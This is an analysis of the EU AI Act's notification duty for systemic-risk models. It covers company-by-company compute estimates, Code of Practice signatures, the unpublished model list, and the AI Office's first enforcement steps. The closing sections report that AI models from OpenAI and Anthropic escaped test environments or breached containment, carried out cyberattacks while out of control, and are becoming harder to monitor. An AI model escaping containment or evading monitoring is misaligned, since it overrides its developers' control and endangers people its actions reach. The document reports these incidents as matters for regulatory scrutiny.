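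The number of developers matters more for supervision than the number of models, since each developer can file several notifications. The 12 developers on Epoch's list fall within the range of 5 to 15 providers that the drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed, although the two groups may not be the same. The drafters gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of covered models. Because the Commission appointed the drafters, these examples are some evidence of which models are covered, but they were not an official classification. All three are existing models, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

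### The record for each company

The table takes its signatures from the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which listed 21 signatories in September 2026 and noted that xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission mentions no other exception, so the table treats the rest as signatories of the whole Code. The compute figures are Epoch's estimates for earlier models, because its list stops before the duty to notify began. Whether the newer models exceed the threshold is therefore an inference, as is their availability in the EU.

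| Company | Model released after 2 August 2025 that probably exceeds 10^25 FLOP | Signed the Code? | Company statement that it notified | Official confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, judging by GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes, whole Code | None found | None found |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging by Claude Sonnet 4 at 5.0 × 10^25 | Yes, whole Code | None found | None found |
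| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, judging by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Epoch puts above the threshold without a figure | Yes, whole Code | Not checked | None found |
| Microsoft | None identified | Yes, whole Code | Not checked | None found |
| Amazon | None identified | Yes, whole Code | Not checked | None found |
| Meta | None identified; Llama 4 Behemoth was at 5.2 × 10^25 while still in training | No | Not checked | None found |
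| xAI | Any successor to Grok 4, which was at about 5 × 10^26 | Safety and Security chapter only | None found | None found |
| Mistral | Possibly Mistral Medium 3.5; the earlier Mistral Large 2 was at 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes, whole Code | None found | None found |
| ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu AI | None identified; earlier models were between 1.1 and 3.6 × 10^25 | No | Not checked | None found |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | None identified | No | Not checked | None found |

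"Not checked" means that the company's own documents have not yet been searched. In the column on company statements, "none found" is provisional, because a statement could still turn up in a system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), a safety framework or a prospectus such as Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). In the last column, "none found" is based on the Commission's general statements about notification, which do not name any company.

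Google probably had a duty to notify the AI Office of Gemini 3 Pro. A model released after August 2025 requires a notification only if it exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, its developer offers it in the EU or plans to, and it comes from a new pre-training run. The last condition is usually the hardest to establish, but Google wrote that Gemini 3 Pro was not a modification of an earlier model. As Google's new flagship, the model also very likely met the compute threshold. Google launched it in November 2025, so it had probably planned the training run by August. If so, under the Commission's Guidelines it should have notified by 16 August 2025.

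For OpenAI and Anthropic, the evidence about any single release is weaker, because neither has said clearly which products share a pre-training run. But both companies released a series of flagship models in the 16 months after the duty began, and they are unlikely to have built all of them on training runs from before August 2025. Each has therefore probably had to notify at least once, though it is impossible to say for which product.

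Microsoft and Amazon are large signatories that sell access to other companies' models, but selling access does not make them the providers of those models. Neither has a model of its own on Epoch's list. This is stronger evidence that Microsoft had no qualifying model than that Amazon had none, because Epoch reviewed Microsoft's recent releases exhaustively but those of most other developers only briefly. Either company may have trained a larger model since then.

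### Company statements and contacts with the AI Office

OpenAI has come closest to accepting publicly that it has systemic-risk duties. On its customer help page, *EU AI Act*, the company commits to developing models that comply with the Act's applicable requirements. It has also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' policies, describes as aligning OpenAI's practices with the Act's requirements for systemic-risk models. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the Framework makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for systemic-risk oversight under the AI Act and a different company in the group responsible for the duties under California's frontier AI law.

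If those descriptions are accurate, OpenAI has decided which of its companies is responsible for systemic-risk duties in the EU, so it presumably believes that it has such duties or soon will. This fits the serious-incident report it filed in 2026. But OpenAI could have published the Framework without having notified the Commission of GPT-5.5 or any other model, because a framework covers a company's models in general, while a notification concerns one model and includes an estimate of its compute.

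Offers of access are even weaker evidence of notification. *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026) reported in May 2026 that OpenAI planned to give the AI Office access to GPT-5.5 and a version called GPT-5.5-Cyber. Governments were worried at the time that the newest models could find software vulnerabilities and speed up cyberattacks. Any notification of GPT-5.5 would have been due much earlier, probably before its training began, so an offer of access to the finished model doesn't show whether the Commission had already received a compute estimate.

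The Commission has officially confirmed that it held talks with Anthropic. RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* reports that they covered several of the company's models, including some not yet available in the EU. Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, linked the talks to Anthropic's commitment to the Code, which requires it to assess and mitigate risks. He did not say that Anthropic had notified any of the models.

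Anthropic announced in 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, which it believed would advance transparency, safety and accountability. The announcement is not evidence of whether Anthropic notified the AI Office of any particular model.

ConductAtlas reports that Mistral classifies its open-weight model Mistral Medium 3.5 as a general-purpose AI model. This does not establish that the model belongs to the much smaller class of systemic-risk models. Mistral Large 2 was probably above the 10^25 threshold, but Mistral Medium 3.5 may not be.

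Securities filings may not show whether a provider has notified, even though companies can be sued for misleading investors. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus of the company that owns xAI, mentions the AI Act in its risk factors on AI regulation only as an example, alongside laws in California and New York. The same passage describes an inquiry by the Irish Data Protection Commission into Grok's use of personal data. This is unsurprising, because an inquiry can lead to a large fine, while investors would hardly notice a routine filing such as a notification. A prospectus would be more likely to mention a dispute over a notification than the notification itself.

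### Why a signature proves little

The list of signatories is the most visible public record of which companies engage with the rules, but most signatories probably have no systemic-risk model to notify the AI Office about. Of the 21 companies on the Commission's list, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral have a model among Epoch's 33. The other 17 include Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. Epoch found no image generator above 10^25 FLOP.

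The European Commission allows providers to sign even the Safety and Security chapter if they don't have a systemic-risk model and aren't developing or planning one. The chapter would matter to them only if their plans changed.

Signing and notifying are also separate acts. A company signs once for all its models, by emailing a form to the Commission, whereas each notification gives the Commission information about a single model. Most signatures also came before the duty to notify began. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies had signed, and noted that they still had to comply with the Act itself. The Commission later listed 21 companies plus xAI, without explaining the difference.

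Signatories have routine contact with the AI Office through a Signatory Taskforce, which they set up and the Office chairs. A report that a company has met the Office or belongs to the Taskforce therefore shows little more than that the company signed.

Signing the Code makes it somewhat more likely that a company with a very large model has notified. The Code gives signatories four weeks from notification to confirm their Safety and Security Framework, so a signatory that never notified would have trouble explaining when its Framework was due. A company's disclosure that it had submitted a Framework to meet this deadline would be much better evidence than its signature. The disclosure would have to mention the deadline, because companies can also write and submit a Framework before they have anything to notify.

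### Why a refusal to sign is no evidence against notification

The duty to notify under Article 52 of the Act applies whether or not a company has signed the Code. A company that rejects the Code over its commitments on copyright or external evaluation can still send the Commission a compute estimate.

A company outside the Code arguably has more reason to notify than a signatory, because notifying starts the four-week deadline for a Framework only for signatories. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act*, a law firm note, also predicts that the Commission will scrutinise companies more rigorously if they stay out of the Code or sign only part of it. A missing notification would be an easy breach for the Commission to prove and for the company to avoid.

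Seven of the 12 developers on Epoch's list had not signed any part of the Code by September 2026: Meta, Nvidia, Inflection, Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI. The Commission nevertheless says that most of the relevant providers have signed, probably because it counts only companies that have or plan a systemic-risk model for the EU market. That would exclude several of the seven. If Meta and Nvidia were the only non-signatories it counted, five of seven providers would have signed at least the safety chapter. The Commission has not published its count, so this explanation is a guess.

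### Meta, xAI and open-weight developers outside the EU

Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and it was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. Whether it had to notify depends largely on Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model it was training in 2025. Epoch's preliminary estimate of the model's training compute is 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is one of Epoch's better estimates because Epoch could use the number of parameters and the size of the dataset.

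If Meta still intended on 2 August 2025 to release Behemoth in the EU, the Guidelines called for a notification by 16 August. If it had already given up the release, or planned to exclude the EU, it probably had nothing to notify. Outsiders would need to know Meta's plans on 2 August to tell which applied. Meta has until August 2027 to report its older Llama 3.1 405B. It could therefore have complied fully without sending any notification by the end of 2026, unless it had developed another very large model for the EU by then.

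xAI made the unusual choice to sign only the Safety and Security chapter. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties, which apply to every provider of general-purpose models. A company that expected to stay below the systemic-risk threshold would have little reason to choose this chapter and reject the other two. The partial signature is therefore better evidence than a full one that xAI considers itself a provider of systemic-risk models, or expects to become one.

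The largest training run Epoch knows of, Grok 4's, may not yet have required a notification. If Grok 4 was on the EU market by 2 August 2025, xAI has until August 2027 to report it and any later versions from the same pre-training run. If xAI has since pre-trained a new network of similar size for the EU market, it should already have notified the Commission of that network. The names of later Grok models don't show whether they came from Grok 4's pre-training run or a new one.

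For developers outside the EU that publish their models' weights, the first uncertainty is whether the model is on the EU market. It is if the developer offers free downloads to European users as part of a business, but not if the product is meant only for Chinese users. ByteDance's Doubao-pro, which Epoch estimates was trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, may be meant only for Chinese users, although ByteDance would have to notify the AI Office if it planned to sell the model in Europe.

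Some of these models are also close to the threshold. Epoch estimates Huawei's Pangu Ultra at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Zhipu AI's GLM-4 at 1.2 × 10^25. It grades both figures as high-precision, but the 30% margin the Commission permits could put either model below the threshold. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, an American model with downloadable weights, is further above it at 1.8 × 10^25. All three models date from before August 2025, so the transitional period may cover them anyway.

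DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, have no models on Epoch's list. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the threshold compute, and Qwen-2.5 72B about four-fifths. Later models from either company may well have crossed the threshold, but strong test scores are poor evidence that they did, because an efficient developer can score well while staying below it. Epoch's estimate of the older DeepSeek-V2's compute, based on its test scores, was 4.6 times too high.

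If a foreign developer fails to notify, the European companies that use its model don't normally have to, unless they modify the model so heavily that they become providers themselves. Under the Guidelines, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution and another company builds the model into a product for the EU anyway, that company counts as the model's provider and must notify instead. It might then have to report a training run it did not carry out, using figures that only the original developer has.

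## The public list the law requires and what has been published

The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. As of 5 December 2026, no such list appears to be public. Outsiders have to infer which models count as systemic-risk from lists of companies, providers' published documents and estimates of training compute.

A list would show which models the Commission treats as posing systemic risk, but not necessarily which providers had notified it, because the Commission can also designate a model that its provider never reported.

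### What Article 52(6) leaves open

One sentence in Article 52 requires the European Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it current, "without prejudice to" the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets.

The requirement to publish a list has applied since 2 August 2025, but it sets no deadline for the first version and no interval for updates. Providers, by contrast, must notify the Commission within two weeks. After sixteen months of new flagship models, the Commission would have a much weaker case for saying that there is little to list. That argument would have been reasonable in autumn 2025, because providers of existing models had until 2027 to comply.

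Article 52(6) also does not specify what each entry must include. It refers to models, so a list of companies would not be enough, but the Commission could leave out the provider's name, the date of classification, the compute figure and whether it had designated the model. Under the Commission's broad definition of a model, one entry might cover four products with different names, so a customer could use the list only if it gave the product names.

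There is also no rule on when a notified model goes on the list. The company in the earlier example notifies on 25 January 2027, crosses 10^25 FLOP on about 18 March and releases its model on 14 June. The Commission could add the model on any of those dates. The March date fits the law's wording best, because the model does not meet the compute condition before then, but listing it in March would reveal a product three months before its launch. If the company contests the classification, the Commission might prefer to rule on that before listing the model. However, the extra duties apply while the Commission decides, which suggests that the model should be on the list during that time too.

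The transitional rule for existing models postpones providers' duties until August 2027 but does not mention the Commission's duty to publish the list. The Commission could therefore argue either that Llama 3.1 405B is already a systemic-risk model and can be listed now, or that listing should wait until Meta has to notify.

The confidentiality clause limits what the Commission can put on the list but does not remove the duty to publish one. Information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known, so the name of a product on sale across Europe does not qualify. The clause could justify leaving out an unreleased model, but not withholding the whole list once any model on public sale is in the class.

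### Whether a list exists

The most obvious place for a link to a list is the Commission's page for Article 52. On 25 October 2026, the only item under "Other resources" on that page was the Guidelines. On 10 October, the opening part of the Commission's main page on the AI Act had no link to a list either, although that part mostly concerns AI systems. The Commission could have put a list elsewhere on its site, such as on its pages about the AI Office or enforcement, or published one since October. But it would be odd to publish a list without linking to it from the page for the article that requires it.

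No parliamentary answer about the list appears to be public. The closest is a reply about staffing from Commissioner Henna Virkkunen to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, who asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports the reply, and the 40 in its headline are the staff working on AI safety. Müller did not ask about notified models, so the reply is no evidence either way.

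The public record also appears to contain no access-to-documents request for the list. EU law lets any citizen or resident ask the Commission for documents it holds, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A request for the notifications themselves would probably fail on that ground. A request for a document showing how many notifications the Commission has received would be harder to refuse, but the Commission does not have to create one if none exists.

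### The reported decision of May 2026

One web page from June 2026 reports that the Commission adopted a "Decision 2026/SR-01" on 14 May that identified three systemic-risk models. The page does not name the models or link to an official text, and it misstates the duties under the Act. No Commission source appears to support the report, and the page should not count as evidence that a list exists.

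Anyone who comes across a similar report can start by checking the reference number, because the legal acts that the Commission publishes are easy to trace. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs enforcement proceedings, has a number in the EU's Official Journal (2026/1755), a Commission document number (C/2026/4997) and an identifier in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database (32026R1755). "2026/SR-01" matches none of these formats. This is not conclusive, because a decision addressed to a particular company takes effect when the Commission notifies that company and need not appear in the Official Journal. "SR-01" could also be an internal file number. But in that case the report should cite a copy, a press release or an official who confirms it.

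Readers can next check whether the report gets the law right. The extra duties start with a European Commission decision only for some designated models, and the Commission gives no fixed number of days for reporting serious incidents. A report that gives one may be describing the Code of Practice, which does set such limits, or may be wrong. Readers can also check the number of models, since counting three releases from the same pre-training run as three models doesn't follow the Commission's definition.

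Finally, the list the law requires has to contain models. It could easily be confused with the "full list" that Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) announced in August 2025 in *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies signed up* (2025). That list contains the companies that had signed the Code.

Some lists are guesses, and say so. BAUER GROUP's *Systemic Risk*, a draft compliance page by a company that uses other developers' models, names models that "are or may be considered" to pose systemic risk as of March 2026:

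- GPT-4 and GPT-4o
- Claude 3.5 and Claude 4
- Gemini Ultra and Gemini Pro
- Llama 3.1 405B

The page is a sensible attempt, but it mostly lists existing models that the transitional period still covers. It omits GPT-5, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. It also cites Annex XIII for the compute threshold, which is in Article 51. Every company that wants to know its position under the law has to compile the same information itself, with similar chances of error.

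### What other public records can prove

Four kinds of public record partly make up for the missing list.

| Record | What it identifies | What it can support | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Code | Companies | The company has accepted the Code's commitments | Whether it has a systemic-risk model |
| Public summaries of training content | Particular models | The provider treats the model as general-purpose and subject to the Act | Whether training passed 10^25 FLOP |
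| Published safety frameworks and model reports | A company's procedures, or one model's risks | The provider assesses severe risks, and may accept that Article 55 applies | Whether it notified, and whether the Commission agrees |
| Compute databases | Particular models | The model is probably above or below the threshold | Its legal status in the EU |

Of these, the signatory list is the weakest evidence about models, since most signatories probably have no systemic-risk model. But the Commission published it within ten days of the duty to notify taking effect, which shows that it can publish quickly.

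The summaries of training content come closer, because each concerns a particular model. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish one, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reminds them, and open-source providers are not exempt. The Commission's template asks for the date on which the model reached the EU market, which helps to show whether the transitional period applies. It also asks for the amount of training data, but only in broad bands, and the top band for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens. At exactly 10 trillion tokens, a dense model needs about 167 billion parameters to reach the threshold:

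10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^13) ≈ 1.67 × 10^11

The template has no field for the number of parameters. The Commission's example of a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens would fall in the top band for data size, yet its compute is little more than 1% of the threshold.

A missing summary proves even less, since the provider may regard the product as a version of an existing model.

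A published safety framework can be good evidence that a company thinks it has systemic-risk duties, especially if the framework refers to Article 55. A signatory's Framework describes who is responsible for systemic risk, and the European Commission says those people must have enough staff, money, information and computing resources. The Framework can therefore show much about how a company is organised without identifying which of its models are in the class. Model Reports are more specific, but signatories send the full versions to the AI Office. They must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive material. Developers also publish safety reports for customers and other governments, so a report alone is weak evidence of its developer's position under EU law.

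Compute databases are the only records that relate directly to the threshold. The European Commission relied on Epoch AI for its early estimate of the cost of a training run at the threshold. But Epoch's estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more, and compute estimates cannot show whether a model is on the EU market or whether its provider has successfully contested the classification.

If a provider's published summary gives a launch date of November 2025, its model card describes a newly trained model, and independent estimates put the compute at ten times the threshold, the model very probably belongs on the list. The Commission's own view and the date of any notification would still be unknown.

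### Why the high-risk database does not help

The Act also creates a separate public EU database, where providers must register high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk because of what people use it for, so a provider may have to register a small model that ranks job applicants but not a general-purpose model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

The provider of a registered system, such as a recruitment tool, might mention in its description that the system is built on a systemic-risk model. That entry would show that the model was in use but not how the Commission had classified it, and models not built into any high-risk product would be missing from the database. The database will also be of little use in the near term, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems in sensitive areas until December 2027.

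### The Commission's refusal to discuss model versions

In September 2026 the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen, who cites the German technology site heise. That is an easier question than which models pose systemic risk. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The Commission may have refused to confirm whether a version was available in the EU because doing so would come close to confirming that the Act applied to it, which is disputed for research models and for models supplied to a few chosen customers. This is an inference, since the Commission did not give that reason. For released products, it is a more likely explanation than commercial secrecy, because European customers can see what a company offers them. The AI Office may still have the information,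 since the additional questions that Mätzler reported imply some working classification.

The Commission has also withheld details of its other dealings with providers. It confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about a German wiki but would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It also did not identify the companies that received its first requests for information. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the news service Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received one, and that none had answered by the time of publication.

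### The comparison with large online platforms

The Commission is much more open under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On 31 August 2026 it announced that it would classify ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and it named Reddit and Roblox in the same announcement (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). The public therefore knows that ChatGPT is subject to the strictest tier of that law, but has no official confirmation that any model inside ChatGPT is in the AI Act's strictest tier.

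The AI Act and the Digital Services Act, in very similar wording, both require the Commission to ensure that a list is published and to keep it up to date. But under the Digital Services Act the list must appear in the Official Journal, and the publication requirement does not include the AI Act's clause on trade secrets.

The larger difference is how a service or model enters the class. The threshold for platforms and search engines is 45 million monthly users in the EU, as osna.fm's *EU Eyes ChatGPT Under Scrutiny* explains, and companies have to publish their user numbers every six months. The Commission then adopts a decision for each service. In April 2023, about ten weeks after the first numbers were due, it announced 19 designations. Companies can dispute their designations openly, as Zalando and Amazon did in court.

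Under the AI Act, providers send their compute estimates to the Commission in confidence, and a model above the threshold is automatically classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission therefore has no decision to announce unless it designates a model or rules on a provider's objections. A platform with 45 million users is also public by definition, while a model may be months from release. These differences explain why the AI Act's list is harder to compile and why some entries may have to wait, but not why models that have been on sale for a year should be missing.

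### The case for publication and the case for secrecy

Downstream companies would gain the most from a published list. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* notes that the Guidelines offer indicative criteria instead of an exhaustive list or method, which leaves each company to apply them with whatever information it has. A model's classification can change the legal position of a company that modifies it. For example, a company that uses 10^23 FLOP to modify a model and cannot estimate the original model's compute would normally become a provider if the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, but not if it was a systemic-risk model. The company therefore needs to know the original model's classification, which the Commission has not published.

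Researchers could compare an official list with compute estimates and ask about the differences. A large model might be missing because it predates August 2025, because its developer does not offer it in the EU, because the Commission accepted the developer's objections, or because nobody reported it. Competitors have an interest in finding unreported models, since a provider that evaluates its models and reports incidents bears costs that a rival avoids by not reporting its own. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and people could use them more effectively if they knew which models the Office had on file.

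The case for secrecy is strong for unreleased models, because competitors would learn of a coming product if it were listed promptly. If a company uses a model only internally, thieves might also learn from the listing that there was something worth stealing. Neither concern applies to a model the company has already advertised.

Compute figures also deserve protection, because a figure to two significant digits would help rivals estimate what a model cost and how efficiently its developer trained it. But the list does not need to include these figures. A listing would reveal only that the Commission considered the model to have systemic risk, which would be no surprise for a leading company's flagship model.

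An accurate list could also reveal which products come from the same pre-training run, for example by putting three products under one entry. Developers rarely disclose this information. The Commission could avoid revealing it by listing each product separately, but outsiders would then find it harder to tell which releases had needed their own notification.

On balance, the Commission should publish a short list now. It could name each released model and its provider, give the date of the entry, and leave out compute and training history. It could add unreleased models when they launch and, until then, publish only how many it is withholding. This would protect nearly everything that companies have good reason to keep secret.

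Nobody outside the EU institutions can easily force the Commission to publish the list. A member state or the European Parliament could call on the Commission to act and, if it did not respond within two months, sue it in the Court of Justice for failure to act. A private company or researcher would struggle to bring the same action, because private parties can generally challenge only a failure to adopt a measure addressed to them. They could complain to the European Ombudsman, who can investigate the delay and recommend publication but cannot order it.

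## How the AI Office checked providers and followed up

There is no public list of notifications, so only the AI Office can compare those it has received with the models that companies have trained. Until 2 August 2026, it could ask providers questions but could not make them answer. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By early December it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments, and Bloomberg reported that formal investigations were likely to follow. The known questions mostly concern security, risk management and copyright. No public source shows that the Office has checked a provider's compute figure or pursued a company for failing to notify.

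### A year of dialogue

Before the duties began, the Commission promised that the AI Office would spend a year working closely with providers to help them comply, particularly those that followed the Code of Practice, according to the news site EUbusiness. The Office did this mainly through technical compliance dialogues, which the Commission calls a "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and answering providers' questions. The dialogues focused more on how companies managed the risks of their most advanced models than on which companies had such models. The Office also met signatories of the Code in the Signatory Taskforce, but it could not use that forum to reach companies that had not signed.

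Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach in this period as very cooperative. In March 2026, an official complained that larger providers were less cooperative. Bertuzzi reported that the official also wanted companies to take more initiative, even though the Office could not yet compel them.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission also planned to rely on "qualified alerts" from the scientific panel as a check in this period. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model, so it can tell the Commission about a model that the provider has not reported. Article 90 applied only from August 2026. However, the classification rules, which applied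 a year earlier, also mention alerts, and the Commission considered that the Office could act on them from the start.

For about ten of the twelve months, there was no panel to send alerts, although these were meant to serve as the interim check. Experts could apply until 14 September 2025, but the European Commission appointed them only in June 2026, according to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel does not appear to have published or announced an alert since then.

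### The powers that began in August 2026

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out, in order, the escalating steps the Commission can now take. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to supply technical documentation, model reports and other information. If that is not enough to assess compliance, or if the panel has sent an alert about systemic risks, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply with its obligations or reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

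Before evaluating a model or requiring measures, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour. A provider could therefore end a dispute about its safeguards without a fine.

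WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, so a small developer could be fined far more than 3% of its turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The equivalent percentage is 4% under the EU's data protection law and 6% under the Digital Services Act.

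The Commission said it would continue the dialogues and, if anything, intensify them, and would use its new formal powers where talks were not enough.

### What the procedural rules add

The detailed rules for using these powers are in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers took effect.

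Under the rules on access, the Commission can ask for much more than the provider's ordinary online interface, including access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can ask to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it, and can request every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Its decision must specify the technical means and time limit for access, and may set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot hinder an evaluation with a slow connection. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were testing.

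The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this work. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. This may be difficult in a small field where many of the best evaluators work for the companies they evaluate. The AI Office held a workshop on the problem and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

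In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It must first find, prima facie, that the provider has broken the Act and that there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. Failing to notify could count as the breach but would not make the case urgent, so the Commission would also have to show that the model itself was dangerous. The regulation's recitals do not explain the legal basis for interim measures, and a provider could argue in court that procedural rules cannot create a new power.

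A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. After receiving the findings, it can ask to see the file. It then gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. Normally, only outside lawyers and experts it has named in advance can read the unredacted versions. The provider has no right to see the scientific panel's correspondence and internal documents, so a company that the panel had reported for failing to notify might never see the original alert. The Commission would still have to give the company the documents it relied on in its findings.

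The regulation may also affect the two-week notification deadline. Article 12 provides that periods under the Act start on the working day after the event, so a company that learned on a Friday that its model would cross the threshold would start counting on Monday. But the regulation's stated subject is evaluations and fines, so providers would be unwise to rely on the extra days.

### Fines for a missing notification

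The Commission can fine a provider for failing to notify. Article 101 allows a fine when a provider has intentionally or negligently "infringed the relevant provisions of this Regulation". Article 52(1) places the duty to notify directly on providers of general-purpose models, so it is very likely a relevant provision. Article 101 also specifically lists failing to comply with a request for information, refusing access to a model and failing to carry out a required measure, but it does not list a missing notification.

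The Commission's power to designate a model is a weak remedy for a provider's failure to notify, because designation gives the model the status it should have had anyway. If designation were the only consequence, a provider would lose nothing by waiting for the Commission to find the model.

The Commission would still have to prove intent or negligence. A provider that carefully estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP but actually used 1.1 × 10^25 was probably not negligent, because its error was within the 30% margin in the Guidelines, whereas a provider that trained at the same scale without making an estimate probably was negligent.

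The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing breach the period starts only when the breach ends. Suppose a provider should have notified the Commission by 16 August 2025 but did not do so until 1 March 2027. If the delay counts as a continuing breach, the five years would start on the day it notified, and the Commission could fine it until 1 March 2032. A request for information about the breach would restart the five years, up to a normal maximum of ten.

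No fine under Article 101 appears to be public as of early December 2026, for this breach or any other.

### The first requests for information

According to Mätzler, the first requests were dated 24 August 2026 and titled "Simple request for information". They became public two days later. A Commission spokesman said they had gone to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and training (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

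Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, while only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. The figure of more than 30 is therefore not the Commission's count of systemic-risk providers. The safety questions fit Mätzler's account that systemic-risk providers had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

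According to Virkkunen, the copyright questions went to developers that, during the informal year, had not published the form about their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

On safety, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release. She added that some providers had not received these questions because the Commission had already had very close dialogue with them. A company that received no safety request may therefore still have a systemic-risk model, and a full list of recipients would not show which companies had notified.

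The word "simple" probably comes from EU competition law, where a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a simple request but not for leaving it unanswered. Euractiv describes a similar procedure under the AI Act, in which the Commission would send a second request before it could fine a company for not answering. Article 101 of the Act does not treat simple requests differently, and Christoph reads it as allowing a fine whenever a provider fails to respond.

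### Why some reports give October

Several reports place the start of enforcement in October 2026, mainly because Virkkunen discussed it in two speeches that month. On 9 October she told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. On 14 October, in Dublin, she said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes both speeches. On the day of the Dublin speech, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers who missed the news in August could easily take these for the first requests.

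dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that were out of control. The Commission asked about these incidents in October, but it had first used its power to demand information earlier.

In November, according to Uuk's summary, the news outlet Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked the two companies for additional information. This may have been another request or a later report of the October request. The Commission said only that the panel had contributed questions since its meeting on 9 October, so it is unclear which.

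### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The two companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. This is the clearest known case in which it moved from cooperation to compulsion, as it had said it would when talks were not enough.

The European Commission has confirmed its main questions. It asked each company to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the company had since changed in its risk assessment and its safety and security practices. According to Rapporteur, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about containment breaches is the most useful for supervision because it requires companies to disclose incidents they had not made public.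 It might also reveal a model that the Office did not know about.

Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. On the record, a Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced proceedings against either company.

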